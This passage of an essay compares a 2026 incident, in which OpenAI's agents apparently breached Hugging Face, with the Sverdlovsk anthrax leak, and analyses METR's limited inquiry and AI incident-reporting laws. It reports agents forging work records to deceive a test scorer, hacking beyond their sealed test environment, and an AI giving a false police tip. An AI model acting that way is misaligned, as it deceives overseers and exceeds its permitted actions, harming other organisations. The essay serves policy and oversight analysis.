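Compound 19 and OpenAI both deliberately developed something dangerous out of public view, and outsiders relied on each organization to explain what had gone wrong. OpenAI set the period that METR's investigation could cover, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and could redact any non-public information except the basic terms of the engagement. The investigators could not question the main model or examine the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. However, they stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where their report noted it.

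METR's inquiry was much better than any the Soviet Union permitted. METR published its findings 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure, whereas Meselson's team reached Sverdlovsk thirteen years after the release. METR had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including their reasoning. The records were not fully reliable, because about 7% showed signs that agents had faked some of the actions in them. The fakes that investigators noticed were small tests, and the agents' reasoning indicated that they meant to deceive the scorer, not people.

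Concealment was difficult in any case because Hugging Face detected the attack itself and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realized its own agents were involved. The families in Sverdlovsk had no such evidence. The earlier warning signs, unlike the attack, remained inside OpenAI until its own reports described them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on the technical report for its account of the signs OpenAI had missed or failed to act on. An AI accident without an outside victim may therefore stay hidden much longer.

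On 28 July, METR called for fuller independent investigations of such incidents. The next day, it agreed with OpenAI on the scope of its own inquiry. The Decoder reports that the fuller investigations would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehavior and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR's August inquiry covered neither question. The NTSB, which investigated the Uber crash, can subpoena records, but METR had only the access OpenAI chose to give it.

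Governments have some of the power that METR lacks. California can seek documents through its lawsuit against OpenAI, and 15 states were pressing the company for answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement wrongly says that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model. Huo's 2026 NPR report, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, notes that California began investigating after the attack and concluded that it was "entirely foreseeable". A Soviet prosecutor could not have reached such a conclusion about Compound 19 in public.

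The two cases differ most in the harm they caused. At least 66 people died in Sverdlovsk, while Hugging Face lost control of some servers and data for a few days. OpenAI's openness after the break-in is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how a laboratory would behave after a disaster that could bankrupt it or send its managers to prison.

### Whether the law would require a report

New laws on AI incidents reduce reliance on voluntary disclosure. Their reporting requirements depend mostly on what harm occurred or what danger an event revealed, so a company does not have to choose between "accident" and "misuse" before reporting.

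California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. Three of the law's four definitions of such an incident require an actual injury, death or catastrophe, and the Hugging Face break-in meets none of those three. The fourth covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

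The agents tampered with records of their work, but it is debatable whether that brings the break-in under the fourth definition. OpenAI could argue that they were deceiving a test scorer rather than the company's monitoring. SB 53 also exempts behavior during an evaluation designed to elicit it. That exemption should not apply here, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking inside a sealed environment, not forged records or an attack on another company.

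New York's RAISE Act originally defined reportable incidents more broadly. Under the version the legislature passed in 2025, a "safety incident" could be a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The break-in fits that definition well. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's law but kept a 72-hour reporting deadline. It takes effect in January 2027, too late to cover the events of July 2026.

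The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The break-in might count as harm to property. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a five-day deadline for reporting them.

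| Rule | What would bring in the break-in | Deadline | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Deception that subverts controls and shows greater catastrophic risk | 15 days | Arguably |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Autonomous behavior or failed controls that show greater risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Probably, had it been in force |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm to property | Without undue delay | Uncertain |
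| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Probably, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol |

The European rules are also hard to apply because the AI Act generally excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and OpenAI never meant to sell the model that did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, so its part in the attack is easier to bring under the rules. Anthropic's false police tip would probably fall outside all of these definitions, because it caused no serious harm and revealed little about catastrophic risk.

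California's threshold for a catastrophe is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. New York's 2025 version required at least 100 people or $1 billion. An AI accident with the known toll of Sverdlovsk, 66 dead and 11 survivors, would have met California's casualty threshold but not New York's.

None of these laws would reliably cover a project like Compound 19. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, and American states have little power to regulate a federal laboratory. If the US government moved dangerous AI research from companies into a secret program, that program could have an accident without reporting it to any of the authorities that now receive such reports.
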